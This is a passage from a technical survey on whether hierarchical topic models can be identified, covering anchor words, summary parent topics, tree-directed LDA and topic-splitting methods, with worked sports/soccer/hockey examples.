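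They compare this to fitting a straight line through data that may not follow one. The line can still be a useful summary, and resampling the data shows how much the line would vary. They used the method to study whether the flavours in reviews of Canadian beers differ by region.

This avoids the question of whether real corpora are separable, but it gives up the guarantee that the topics are the ones that generated the text. Phelan and Campbell choose the anchors once and keep them fixed during resampling, so their error estimates don't account for the possibility that another sample of reviews would have produced different anchors and therefore different topics.

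## Whether nested topics can have anchor words

The anchor-word guarantee requires each topic to have a word that occurs only in that topic. It also requires the topics' shares to vary enough between documents that R, the table of how often pairs of topics occur together, is invertible. A hierarchy can violate either condition. When Arora and colleagues introduced anchor words for topic models, their example was "soccer" as an anchor for sports, which works only if the model has no separate soccer topic. Their theorem and later ones cover topics in general. Applying them to parent and child topics takes short calculations that do not appear in those papers, and the sports example is enough for most of these calculations.

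### Words that belong to one topic

A shared-vocabulary parent can have an anchor. In the three-word tree, "team" appears only in sports, "pitch" only in soccer and "puck" only in hockey. If "team" also appears in the soccer topic, sports needs another word that is in neither child, perhaps "league". Such words may be scarce, because a parent's vocabulary is general almost by definition. In this respect, the upper levels of a tree are more like high school English essays than research papers. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* contrasts the specialised words of research papers with the overlapping topics and generic vocabulary of such essays.

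A summary parent cannot have an anchor word, because each of its words also appears in at least one child. Its children cannot have anchor words either, because the parent gives positive probability to all of their words. If every parent in a tree is a summary, no topic at any level has an anchor word.

The topic proportions are not recoverable either, because one can trade weight on sports for weight on soccer and hockey in equal parts. For example, these three documents are indistinguishable:

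| Sports | Soccer | Hockey | team | pitch | puck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, point out that one earlier guarantee for flat models identifies only the topics at the corners of the shape that encloses the documents. A summary parent lies between its children and is never a corner. (Their own proof, for trees whose documents follow different paths, concerns parents of the other kind.)

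Dropping the summary parent from the model solves the problem. Without it, soccer has the anchor word "pitch" and hockey has "puck", so an anchor-word algorithm can recover both topics. Anyone who wants a sports topic can average the two afterwards.

### When a parent is almost a summary

Suppose the sports topic gives "team" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Sports is then no longer a combination of soccer and hockey, so the trade in the table above fails. A different trade works, because the sports topic itself can change.

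| Word | Sports | Soccer | Hockey | Alternative sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| team | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| pitch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| puck | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The original sports topic equals 0.2 times the alternative plus 0.4 times each child. Any document can therefore keep a fifth of its sports weight on the alternative and move the rest to soccer and hockey in equal parts. Its expected word frequencies stay the same, and no proportion becomes negative. The alternative is a shared-vocabulary parent, so even the kind of parent is not determined by the word frequencies. (Knowing the distribution of topic proportions would help, as it does in LDA, because the trade changes that distribution.)

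The same trade is possible whenever a parent uses every word of one of its children. One subtracts a little of the child from the parent and adds it to the child's share of each document. Ge and Zou use this construction to show that subset separability, their weaker substitute for anchor words, is necessary for a unique factorization. Subset separability requires that no topic's word list contain another's. Their printed proof treats two topics with identical word lists, but the construction also works when one list contains the other, which is the case that matters for a hierarchy.

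Like the anchor-word condition, subset separability rules out parents that are summaries or almost summaries of their children. But it allows some shared-vocabulary parents that the anchor-word condition excludes. Suppose sports shares "stadium" with soccer only and "overtime" with hockey only. Sports has no anchor because it has no word to itself, but soccer lacks "overtime" and hockey lacks "stadium", so neither child's list contains all the parent's words. If "pitch" appears only in soccer and "puck" only in hockey, subset separability holds. A parent with twenty children would need a word that all twenty lack to have an anchor, whereas under subset separability each child can lack a different one of the parent's words.

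Ge and Zou also give an algorithm, Face-Intersect. Each word is a point in a shape whose corners are the topics. Words that appear only in the sports and soccer topics lie on the edge between those two corners, and words that appear only in sports and hockey lie on another edge. The algorithm finds such edges, and the larger faces of the shape, then computes where they meet. The two edges in this example meet at sports. Ge and Zou proved that this recovers the unique factorization in polynomial time if each face holds enough words and the remaining words don't line up by coincidence. An edge needs at least three words with different ratios of its two topics, so "stadium" and "overtime" would each need two more words on their edge.

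In tests on artificial data with five sources and no anchors, Face-Intersect recovered the sources much more accurately than the anchor-word algorithm when there was little noise. The advantage disappeared when the noise reached about 12.5 per cent of the size of the data. Artificial mixtures of real DNA measurements from five cell types gave similar results. None of these tests used text, where rare words make the noise very uneven.

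*Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) also does not require anchor words. Huang and colleagues use the same word-pair frequencies as the anchor-word algorithm and prove that these identify the topics under a much milder condition. According to Chen, He and colleagues, the method chooses the solution whose topic proportions have the smallest determinant. On two news collections, it compared very favourably with earlier methods in coherence and clustering accuracy.

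For nested topics, however, a method that favours small determinants would select the shared-vocabulary parent even if the original parent had generated the documents. Replacing the original sports topic with this alternative multiplies the determinant of R by 0.04. Requiring anchor words, as Phelan and Campbell do, favours the same kind of parent.

### The parent's share has to vary

Even when every topic has an anchor, the documents may use the topics in a way that hides the parent. Suppose each document gives the root a share x and the rest to one of two leaves, chosen by a fair coin regardless of x. With the topics in the order root, first leaf, second leaf,

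$$
R=\begin{pmatrix}
E[x^2] & \tfrac12E[x(1-x)] & \tfrac12E[x(1-x)]\\
\tfrac12E[x(1-x)] & \tfrac12E[(1-x)^2] & 0\\
\tfrac12E[x(1-x)] & 0 & \tfrac12E[(1-x)^2]
\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The two zeros reflect the rule that no document uses both leaves. Multiplying out the determinant gives

$$\det R=\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,E[(1-x)^2].$$

R is therefore invertible only if x varies between documents. If x is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, its variance is 0.0625 and the determinant is about 0.005. If x is 0.5 in every document, the determinant is 0.

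The normalized rows of the word-pair table show the effect. The rows below are for the clean tree, with root "team" and leaves "pitch" and "puck". Each row gives the probabilities that the second word is "team", "pitch" or "puck".

| First word | x is 0.25 or 0.75 | x is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| team | 0.625, 0.188, 0.188 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| pitch | 0.375, 0.625, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| puck | 0.375, 0, 0.625 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

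In the right-hand column, the row for "team" is the average of the other two. It lies in the middle of a line segment instead of at the corner of a triangle, so it doesn't meet the algorithm's criterion for selection, even though "team" is a perfect anchor.

A better algorithm could not solve this either, because different trees can produce the same word frequencies. Suppose the vocabulary also includes "season". In one tree, x is still 0.5, the root is half "team" and half "season", and the leaves are pure "pitch" and pure "puck". In another, the root is pure "team" with a share of 0.25, and each leaf is one-third "season" and two-thirds its own word. Every soccer document is 25 per cent "team", 25 per cent "season" and 50 per cent "pitch" in both trees. All six topics have anchors, but "season" is general vocabulary only in the first tree. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably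 Efficient Algorithm* has an example with the same structure, in which a third topic's share is always the average of the other two.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Novel Word Detection in Separable Topic Models* (2013) normalizes R by dividing each entry by the average shares of both topics. It proves that an algorithm can reliably find the anchors of all topics if and only if no row of the normalized matrix is a weighted average of the others, with nonnegative weights. When the root's share is constant, the rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), whatever that share is. The root always fails the condition because its row is the average of the other two.

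Recovering whole topics requires a slightly stronger condition. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* proves that this recovery is possible exactly when no row is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one, even if some weights are negative. The corners of a square satisfy the first condition but not this one, because the centre is the average of either pair of opposite corners. A word at the centre could belong to either pair of topics. An invertible R satisfies both conditions.

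Small variations in x are enough in theory but require a lot of data. In the clean tree with an average root share of one half, the distance between the "team" row and the midpoint of the leaf rows is proportional to the variance of x. The distance is 0.31 when x takes only the values 0.25 and 0.75. With Blei and colleagues' settings for their journal trees, m = 0.5 and π = 100, the variance is only about 0.0025 and the distance is 0.012. Locating the root's corner with the same relative precision would therefore take more than 600 times as many documents.

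The journal trees did not depend on this, because hLDA uses its single-path rule and priors instead of searching for corners. But where the root's share barely varies, the word counts alone provide little evidence about which words belong in the root, so the priors have more influence.

In a deeper tree, the same requirement applies to every internal node. The node's share, relative to the share of everything below it, must vary between documents. Fewer documents pass through the lower nodes, so there is less data for estimating that variation.

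### Approximate anchors deep in a tree

hLDA draws each topic from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every word a positive probability. Strictly, therefore, no hLDA topic has an anchor. Many may have approximate ones, though, as independent Dirichlet draws usually do when the vocabulary is large enough. Ding (2015), in *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, checked this by simulation with settings from benchmark text collections. hLDA also draws its topics independently, and the tree determines only which documents use them. But that makes the topics' shares very unequal, and small impurities in the leaf anchors can then do a lot of damage.

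In a three-level tree with 100 leaves, suppose the root supplies half of all words and the leaves together supply a quarter. A typical leaf then supplies 0.25 per cent of all words, or 1/200 of what the root supplies. If a leaf's best anchor is 200 times as probable in the leaf as in the root, half of its occurrences come from the root, but an anchor-word algorithm attributes them all to the leaf. As with the impure "pitch" in the flat example, the error appears in another topic, here the root, which loses 1/200 of its words to that leaf. If all 100 leaves have equally good anchors, the root loses half of its words.

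This loss is proportional to the number of leaves. If every node has ten children, each additional level requires anchors ten times as pure to keep the loss the same.

Whether such pure words exist depends heavily on η. In a large vocabulary with η = 0.1, about two-thirds of the words have less than a tenth of the average probability in any given topic. With η = 2.0, the value that Blei and colleagues used for the root of their journal trees, fewer than 2 per cent do. The setting that gives the root a broad vocabulary also makes it leak into the leaves. (These figures describe topics drawn from the prior. A root fitted to a large corpus can assign much lower probabilities to words that it does not need.)

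Unequal shares also increase the amount of data needed. Arora and colleagues' bound on the number of documents contains the fourth power of the ratio of the most common topic's share to the least common topic's. For this tree the ratio is 200, which makes that factor 1.6 billion. The bound is loose, but a leaf that supplies one word in 400 is still harder to estimate than the root.

### Learning a tree from anchored variables

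*Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (Halpern, Horng and Sontag, 2015) uses anchors to learn how the hidden variables in a model depend on each other. Unlike in a topic model, each hidden variable is either on or off in a document, and each word is either present or absent. An anchor is a word that depends directly on only one hidden variable. An expert supplies the anchors, and the method also requires information about how reliable each anchor is.

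In this model, nested topics can each have an anchor word. Suppose "league" appears in half of the documents about sports and never elsewhere, and "pitch" appears in 80 per cent of the documents about soccer and never elsewhere. If "pitch" appears in 16 per cent of all documents, the soccer variable is on in 16/0.8 = 20 per cent. If the two words appear together in 8 per cent of documents, the soccer and sports variables are both on in 8/(0.5 × 0.8) = 20 per cent. We can therefore infer that soccer is never on without sports, without observing either variable directly.

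The method uses these pairwise probabilities to build the tree that captures the strongest dependencies. Suppose 40 per cent of documents are about sports, and these are split evenly between soccer and hockey. Sports then shares 0.32 bits of information with each of the two, while soccer and hockey share only 0.07 bits with each other, so the method places sports between them in the tree.

Halpern and colleagues proved that the recovered graph converges to the true one up to Markov equivalence, meaning that both graphs imply the same conditional independencies. For a tree, this determines the links but not their direction. For example, a tree in which sports is the parent of soccer and hockey is equivalent to one in which soccer is the parent of sports and sports is the parent of hockey. When topics are nested, the recovered probabilities can determine the direction, because soccer never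 occurs without sports but sports does occur without soccer.

Nesting causes a problem in the next step, which estimates how much each variable raises the probability of other words, such as "team". To isolate the effect of sports, the estimator for trees needs documents in which soccer is on but sports is off, and there are none. Halpern and colleagues therefore require that no hidden variable determine another.

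The slower estimator holds all of a variable's neighbours constant at once, at any combination of values. One can therefore compare documents about sports in general, with the soccer and hockey topics both off, with documents not about sports. This works only if such general documents exist. If every sports document is about soccer or hockey, one can assign "team" to the parent topic or to both children without changing the data, the same kind of swap that was possible with word lists.

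The researchers tested the method on 16,268 emergency patients with 23 possible conditions and on programming questions with 50 possible tags. Modelling the dependencies between conditions or tags helped predict a missing one. But a tree of hidden variables need not be a hierarchy of general and specific ones. The links in the medical tree joined conditions that occur together, such as asthma and allergic reactions, neither of which is a special case of the other.

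The anchors also kept the variables tied to their intended meanings. When Halpern and colleagues continued fitting the model by maximizing likelihood without the anchors, predictions got worse, and the "headache" variable came to represent long lists of symptoms that patients did not have.

### More topics than words

Each topic needs its own anchor word, so topics cannot all have one if they outnumber the words in the vocabulary. Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2013) proved in *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* that a bag-of-words model with more topics than words is not identifiable in general. They also proved that it can become identifiable if topics are persistent, meaning that several successive words come from the same topic.

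For persistence over two words, their theorem has three main conditions:

1. The topic proportions must vary enough between documents, as with R.
2. One must be able to assign each topic two of its words so that no two topics get the same pair.
3. Every group of k topics must be linearly independent, where k is at least the square of the number of words in the broadest topic.

The second condition permits nested word lists. In the summary tree, soccer can take "team" and "pitch", hockey can take "team" and "puck", and sports can take "pitch" and "puck". The condition that these researchers cite for ordinary bag-of-words models always excludes nested lists, because it requires any two topics together to use at least two more words than the broadest topic does. A parent and child with nested lists together use only the parent's words.

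The third condition excludes the summary tree. Sports has three words, so every group of nine topics would have to be independent, but even the tree's three topics are not independent. The condition is generally hard to meet with broad parent topics, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, no topic can use more than 100. The theorem also allows exceptions for special word probabilities that would almost never arise by chance, such as an exact average.

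These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so persistence can still help when they fail. Two successive words from the summary sports topic are "pitch" and "puck", in either order, with probability 1/8, but two successive words from soccer alone or hockey alone are never that pair. A document wholly about sports therefore differs from one split evenly between soccer and hockey, although their expected word counts are the same. Using the theorem in practice would be much harder, because it assumes exact frequencies for ordered groups of four words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10¹⁶ such groups.

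## Tree-directed topic models: a proof that some topic trees are identifiable

hLDA often recovers the right tree in simulations, and anchor-word methods recover topics with a guarantee, but neither result shows that documents determine the tree itself. Chakraborty and colleagues say that nobody had previously studied whether a topic hierarchy is identifiable. They took hLDA as their inspiration and defined a tree-directed model that is simple enough for a proof. The model does not need anchor words. The rule that every document stays on one path does much of the same work.

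### One LDA model per path

The tree-directed model generates documents as follows:

1. Fix a finite rooted tree with a different topic at every node.
2. For each document, draw one of the paths from the root to a leaf.
3. Generate the document's words by LDA, using only the topics on that path.

The whole corpus is therefore a mixture of several small LDA models, one per path, and models whose paths overlap have topics in common.

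In a tree with seven topics, news might be the root, with sports and finance below it. Soccer and hockey are below sports, and mortgages and shares are below finance. Each of the four paths from the root has three topics, so a document's expected word frequencies are a weighted average of the three topics on its path. The document is therefore a point in a triangle with those topics at its corners. The soccer and hockey triangles share the edge from news to sports, while the soccer and mortgages triangles share only the news corner. Longer paths give shapes with more corners, called polytopes, which share corners in the same way.

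### From the documents to the triangles

Suppose the documents are so long that the word frequencies in each one reveal its exact point. One can then work back from the points to the tree:

1. Find the planes that contain a positive fraction of the documents. If the four triangles lie in four different planes, any two of these planes meet in a line at most, and a document falls exactly on that line with probability zero. Each path therefore has its own plane, and no other plane contains a positive fraction of the documents.
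2. Within each plane, find the smallest triangle that contains all the points. Its corners are the topics, because the Dirichlet distribution reaches every mixture.
3. Compare the triangles to see which topics they share.
4. Arrange the topics in a tree that has these paths.

The first step fails if the triangles lie in the same plane. With a vocabulary of three words they always do, because all distributions over three words lie in one plane. Chakraborty and colleagues draw their seven-topic tree with three words, which makes the shared corners easy to see but violates one of the conditions of their theorem. They also ran a simulation with the same tree and 30 words, where the triangles can lie in different planes.

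A two-level tree shows how badly identifiability can fail without such a condition. The root is sports, and its only children are soccer and hockey. Soccer is half "team" and half "pitch", and hockey is half "team" and half "puck". Both Dirichlet parameters on each path are 1, so the share of sports in a document is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The possible mixtures on each path form a line segment. If sports is a weighted average of soccer and hockey, the two segments lie end to end on one line, and all of the following trees generate the same distribution of documents.

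| Sports topic (team, pitch, puck) | Probability of the soccer path | Probability of the hockey path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In each case, the documents are spread evenly along the line from soccer to hockey. Flat LDA with only those two topics and parameters of 1 gives the same even spread. So we can't use the word counts to locate the sports topic or show that it exists, no matter how many documents we have or how long they are.

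### Why the single path can replace anchor words

The sports topic moves slightly off that line if "team" has a probability of 0.6 and the other two words have 0.2 each. This is the parent from the previous section that was almost a summary of its children. None of the three topics has an anchor word, and the word frequencies alone were also consistent with a sports topic made up entirely of "team".

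That alternative is impossible in the tree-directed model, because each document can use topics from only one path. Switching to the alternative would move some of a document's sports weight to soccer and hockey in equal parts, so a document on the soccer path would have to contain some hockey. Geometrically, the two segments now meet at an angle, and their common point is the sports topic.

The Dirichlet distribution also removes the problem of a constant parent share, because it makes the share vary from document to document.

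The seven topics also don't have to be linearly independent as a group. Each document involves only three topics, so the argument only needs those three to form a proper triangle. With a vocabulary of four words, for example, at most four topics can be linearly independent, but the word distributions fill a three-dimensional space, where the four triangles can still lie in different planes.

All of this depends on documents following the rule. If some soccer articles also discuss hockey, their points lie off both segments, and the angle between the segments becomes harder to see. The angle is even harder to see when the parent is close to the line between its children. The sports topic above is only 0.12 from the line between soccer and hockey, and the sampling noise in that direction is about 0.035 for a 300-word document. A soccer document with half its words from sports is only 0.06 from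 the line, which is less than twice the noise.

### What makes one topic the parent of another

The triangles give sets of topics without any order. The order comes from how many paths each topic is on.

| Topic | Soccer path | Hockey path | Mortgages path | Shares path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| news | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| sports | yes | yes | | |
| finance | | | yes | yes |
| soccer | yes | | | |
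| hockey | | yes | | |
| mortgages | | | yes | |
| shares | | | | yes |

News is on all four paths, so it is the root. Every path through soccer also goes through sports, but one path goes through sports and not soccer, so sports is above soccer. In general, one topic is above another if it is on all of the other's paths and at least one more, and a parent can be identified this way because several branches share it.

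In a lemma, Chakraborty and colleagues require every internal node to have at least two children for the tree to be unique. If a node has only one child, its topic and its child's topic are on exactly the same paths, so one can swap them, along with their Dirichlet parameters, without changing the distribution of the documents.

Suppose someone removes every hockey article from the corpus. Sports and soccer are now on a single path, and the documents don't show which is more general. If the finance articles are also removed, only the chain of news, sports and soccer is left. This is ordinary LDA with three topics, and all six orders fit equally well. More generally, a stretch of k topics without branching has k! possible orders.

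A researcher could fix the order in advance, for example by assuming that higher topics supply more words, but the order would then come from that assumption rather than from the data. A reader knows that "team" is more general than "pitch", but the model doesn't use the words' meanings, so it needs a second branch that uses "team" without "pitch".

The same comparison can show that no tree fits. Paisley and colleagues criticize the single-path rule with the examples of an ESPN web article about an injured player and a sports medicine journal article about a type of athletic injury. Suppose each document in a corpus combines one of three sets of topics: {news, sports, soccer}, {news, medicine, drugs} or {news, sports, medicine}. Sports and medicine appear together in the third kind of document, so they have to be on one path. But each also appears without the other, so neither topic's set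 of documents contains the other's, and neither topic can be above the other. The topics could still be identifiable from their triangles, and a network like pachinko allocation's could join them, but a tree with one node per topic could not.

A program that only considers trees would produce a tree that doesn't show this conflict. It might copy the medicine topic into the sports branch, or put the injury articles on whichever path fits them best, even if none fits well. Identifiability within the family of tree-directed models does not prevent this, because the true model is outside that family.

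### What short documents can determine

The geometric argument relies on very long documents. Documents of n words give only the probabilities of groups of up to n words, and these may not determine the tree. In the example with sports, soccer and hockey, there are seven unknowns if the Dirichlet parameters are known: two word probabilities for each of the three topics and one probability for the choice of path. Two-word documents provide only five independent numbers, since there are six unordered pairs of words and their probabilities sum to one. Many trees therefore fit two-word documents equally well. Three-word documents provide nine independent numbers, which may be enough, although having more numbers than unknowns doesn't prove it.

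For a single path, there is now a much more complete answer. Chakraborty and Nguyen worked on it with two other statisticians in a paper on flat LDA, by Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture of product models*. They connected LDA to the simpler model in which each document has only one topic. For two words v and w, the connection is

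$$P_{\text{LDA}}(v,w)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,P_{\text{one topic}}(v,w)+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,P(v)P(w),$$

where α is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. This is the Chinese restaurant process with words as customers. Two words share a table, and therefore a topic, with probability 1/(1 + α). Otherwise, each gets its own independently drawn topic.

For example, take flat LDA with the soccer and hockey topics from the two-level tree and a parameter of 1 for each, so α = 2. The probability that both words are "pitch" is 1/12, and the probability that a given word is "pitch" is 1/4. Solving the equation gives 3 × 1/12 − 2 × 1/16 = 1/8 for the one-topic model. This is correct because half the documents in that model would be about soccer, and both words in a soccer document would be "pitch" with probability 1/4.

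Do and colleagues proved a formula of this kind for documents of any length, in both directions. If α is known, LDA topics are therefore identifiable exactly when the same topics would be identifiable from documents with one topic each. That simpler problem is well studied, and results on it give document lengths that are always sufficient to identify K true topics.

| Condition on the true topics | Words needed if K is known | Words needed if the fitted model may have extra topics |
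|---|---|---|
| All different | 2K − 1 | 2K |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Each has an anchor word | 2 | 2 |

A path with three topics thus needs at most five words per document, or three if the topics are linearly independent, and real articles are far longer.

The first row surprisingly includes summary parents, which can be identified because the Dirichlet distribution is known. The proportions in a single document remain ambiguous, but adding a sports topic changes how documents are distributed between the two ends, and this change can be detected with enough documents.

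The difference may be very small, though. Suppose one LDA model has three equally common topics (soccer, hockey and their average) and another has only two, also equally common.

| Word | Soccer | Sports | Hockey | Mostly soccer | Mostly hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pitch | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.046 |
| puck | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.454 |

With the same α, the first three topics and the last two generate identical distributions of three-word documents, apart from rounding in the table. Four-word documents distinguish them, but with α = 3, the probability that all four words are "pitch" differs by only about 4 in 100,000. A difference this small could easily come from topic proportions that don't quite follow a Dirichlet distribution.

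### How quickly the estimates improve

Do and colleagues also calculated how quickly Bayesian estimates of the topics and their average shares approach the truth. For d documents of n words, with n at least as large as their theorem requires, the error shrinks at a rate of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(dn)}{d}}\ \text{ if } K \text{ is correct},\qquad \left(\frac{\log(dn)}{d}\right)^{1/4}\ \text{ if it is too large}.$$

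Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many documents when the number of topics is right and about sixteen times as many when there are extra topics. Each extra topic either approaches a true topic or loses its weight, so the popular topics remain meaningful.

Longer documents make these rates slightly worse because of the logarithm, but they improved the bound for the smallest enclosing shape, a method that didn't use the distribution of topic proportions. Here the Dirichlet distribution is known, so every document helps to locate the topics, even one far from any corner.

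The rates require every true topic to give every word at least some minimum probability, a condition that real topics may not meet. This excludes exact anchor words, so the theorem doesn't provide a rate for the two-word case, even though the topics are identifiable there. Do and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their results are specific to Dirichlet distributions.

These results also don't automatically extend from one path to a tree. If researchers knew the path of every document, they could treat each path as a separate LDA model. In practice they have to infer the paths, and the paths to two siblings with similar vocabularies have nearly the same triangle. If an unnecessary leaf copies its sibling, both paths have exactly the same triangle and the condition on planes fails.

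Chakraborty and colleagues derived rates for the tree-directed model, but they assumed that the tree and the Dirichlet parameters were known. Their rates therefore describe how well one can estimate the topics at the nodes of a given tree, not how well one can find the tree. Identifiability means that, under the theorem's conditions, a different tree could not generate the same distribution of documents. It doesn't establish how many documents are needed to tell the two trees apart, or how to search through the possible trees.

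The paper also applies the model to *New York Times* articles from 2016. Unlike the simulations, these articles have no true tree to compare with the fitted one, only the sections the editors chose. They are also a hard test of the single-path rule, because some articles belong on more than one branch. A report on how a city will pay for a new stadium, for example, belongs under both sports and finance.

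## Building a tree by splitting topics

The identifiability proof for tree-directed models doesn't provide a way to search the possible trees. A common shortcut avoids this search by dividing the collection into two groups of documents, dividing one of those groups again, and continuing until there are enough groups. These divisions form a tree, and the method needs no prior over trees.

### Why two topics are easy to fit

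*Fast Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Document Clustering* (Kuang and Park, 2013) divides each group of documents by approximating its word frequencies as a product AW of two matrices with no negative entries. To minimize the squared error, the algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for each document with the topics fixed and finding the best topics with the weights fixed.

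Each step is difficult because negative numbers aren't allowed. With k topics, each weight in a document is either zero or positive, which gives 2ᵏ possible patterns. An algorithm normally has to search for the right pattern, but with two topics there are only four, so it can check each one directly.

For example, suppose soccer is half "team" and half "pitch", hockey is half "team" and half "puck", and a document is 30 per cent "team" and 70 per cent "pitch". Without the ban on negative weights, the best fit is 1.13 times soccer minus 0.27 times hockey. Since one weight is negative, the algorithm compares the best fit using soccer alone with the best fit using hockey alone. Soccer fits better, with a weight of 1. The algorithm skips the fourth pattern, with both weights zero, because it never fits better than a single topic.

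A tree with k leaves takes k − 1 such splits, so the computation grows at most in proportion to k. The computation for fitting k topics at once includes terms in k² and k³. On about 765,000 Reuters articles, Kuang and Park's method took 7 minutes, while the flat factorization took 6.5 hours. Repeated splitting with an older solver took 12.5 minutes, so most of the speedup came from splitting rather than from the new solver.

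### Choosing the next split

Each document joins whichever of the two topics has the larger weight in it. The method tries splitting every current leaf and keeps the split with the highest score. Kuang and Park's score is high if the leaf's top words divide between the two potential children. It is low if both children have the same top words, or if one child resembles the leaf and the other is a group of unrelated outliers.

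To calculate the score, the method gives each word a gain. If a word has rank i in the leaf, r is the lower of its two positions in the children's rankings, and the vocabulary has V words, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\log(V-i+1)}{\log(V-r+1)}.$$

The method then measures how close the high-gain words are to the top of each child's ranking, and multiplies the results for the two children. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the leaf's top word has a gain of 1.00 if it is among the top words of both children. The gain is only 1.08 if the word has rank 5,000 in one child, but 3.84 if it has rank 9,990. The score therefore mostly rewards words that appear in one child and are almost absent from the other, which makes them close to being anchor words.

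In their experiments, Kuang and Park treated a potential child as a set of outliers if its sibling was at least nine times as large and its own score was low enough. The method sets these documents aside and tries the split again. After three failed attempts, it puts them back and stops splitting that leaf. It keeps splitting other leaves until the tree has a chosen number of leaves or no score exceeds a chosen threshold. The root always passes this threshold because the algorithm sets its score to infinity.

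On labelled collections, the leaves matched the known classes better than the clusters from flat factorization, especially when the classes were fine-grained. Each comparison treated the current leaves as a flat partition, so it tested the groups but not the links between them. The researchers set the maximum number of leaves to the number of classes, which someone with an unlabelled collection would not know.

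In *DC-NMF*, Du, Kuang and colleagues used the topics at the leaves as the starting point for a flat factorization. One round of refitting improved the match with the known classes in every case, probably because a document in the tree stays in its branch even after a bad split, while the flat model can assign it any topic. Kuang and Park list this hard assignment of documents to branches as a shortcoming of their method.

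Du and colleagues also show a tree of 100,361 *New York Times* articles. The first split sensibly separates politics and the economy from the arts and lifestyle. Further down, one node has the top words "companies", "percent", "billion", "market" and "company", which describe only one of its two children. The other child, a leaf with the top words "dr", "patients", "health", "medical" and "doctors", contains nearly half of the node's articles. Similarly, a branch about hotels and houses sits below a node whose first two words are "film" and "movie". A binary tree has to pair every group with another, even if none is suitable.

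### A tree from a single topic

Du and colleagues prove that each additional topic lowers the smallest achievable error until the factorization is exact. Because real word counts are noisy, an exact factorization usually requires very many topics, so better fit alone is not evidence that a split is real. Their preferred rule splits the group where the error falls most, which determines the order of the splits but not when to stop.

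Repeated splitting can produce a neat tree even if every document comes from the same topic. Suppose "pitch" and "puck" are equally likely in that topic and each document has 100 words. The share of "pitch" then varies between documents by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Two rounds of splitting each group at its average share of "pitch" give approximately the following tree.

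| First split | Average share of "pitch" | Second split | Average share of "pitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| more "pitch" | 54% | much more | 57% |
| | | slightly more | 52% |
| more "puck" | 46% | slightly less | 48% |
| | | much less | 43% |

The groups differ only because the method selected them for that difference. If each document continued for another 100 words, about half of those words would be "pitch" in every group.

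Building the tree from the bottom has the same problem. *A Multiscale Geometric Method for Capturing Relational Topic Alignment* (2025) uses distances between topics and Ward's linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger increases the total squared error least. If run to the end, this procedure joins any set of topics into one tree, whether or not they are related. *Parallel Hierarchical Clustering using Rank-Two Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* reports that splitting uncovers more structure than a flat factorization. But a tree always has more structure than a flat list, so one still has to check whether the extra structure comes from the data.

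### Finding child topics from word triples

*Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) splits topics instead of sets of documents. In its model, every document has its own proportions over the children of each internal node. To generate a word, the model moves down the tree from the root, choosing a child at each node according to these proportions, and draws the word from the leaf it reaches. The word distribution of an internal node is the weighted average of its children's distributions, so every parent is a summary parent.

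Their method, STROD, finds the children of one node at a time. Let child z have word distribution φ_z and Dirichlet parameter α_z, and let α be the sum of these parameters. M₁ is the average word distribution at the node, and E₂ is the table of probabilities for pairs of words from it. Then

$$M_2=(\alpha+1)E_2-\alpha\,M_1\otimes M_1=\sum_z\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha}\,\varphi_z\otimes\varphi_z,$$

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. This is the same correction that earlier converted an LDA probability of 1/12 into a one-topic probability of 1/8. A longer formula for triples gives

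$$M_3=\sum_z\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha}\,\varphi_z\otimes\varphi_z\otimes\varphi_z.$$

M₂ has infinitely many decompositions of this form. For example, if two topics are equally common, (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 and (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2 give the same M₂ as φ₁ and φ₂. They give a different M₃, so triples can identify the correct decomposition, as anchor words did for pairs.

The algorithm finds the topics as follows:

1. Use M₂ to rescale the space so that the child topics become perpendicular.
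2. Start with a random vector, multiply it into the rescaled M₃ twice, and set the length of the result to one. Repeat until the vector stops changing.
3. Convert the vector back into a topic, subtract its contribution from the rescaled M₃, and look for the next one.

If the children are equally common, each round of the second step squares the ratio between the vector's components along any two children. A ratio of 4 to 3 becomes about 100 to 1 after four rounds.

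To continue down the tree, the method divides each word's count among the children in proportion to how often each child produces that word. If sports accounts for 70 per cent of all occurrences of "goal", the method assigns 70 per cent of the word's count in every document to sports, even in an article about a bank's sales goals. It then repeats the calculation inside each child.

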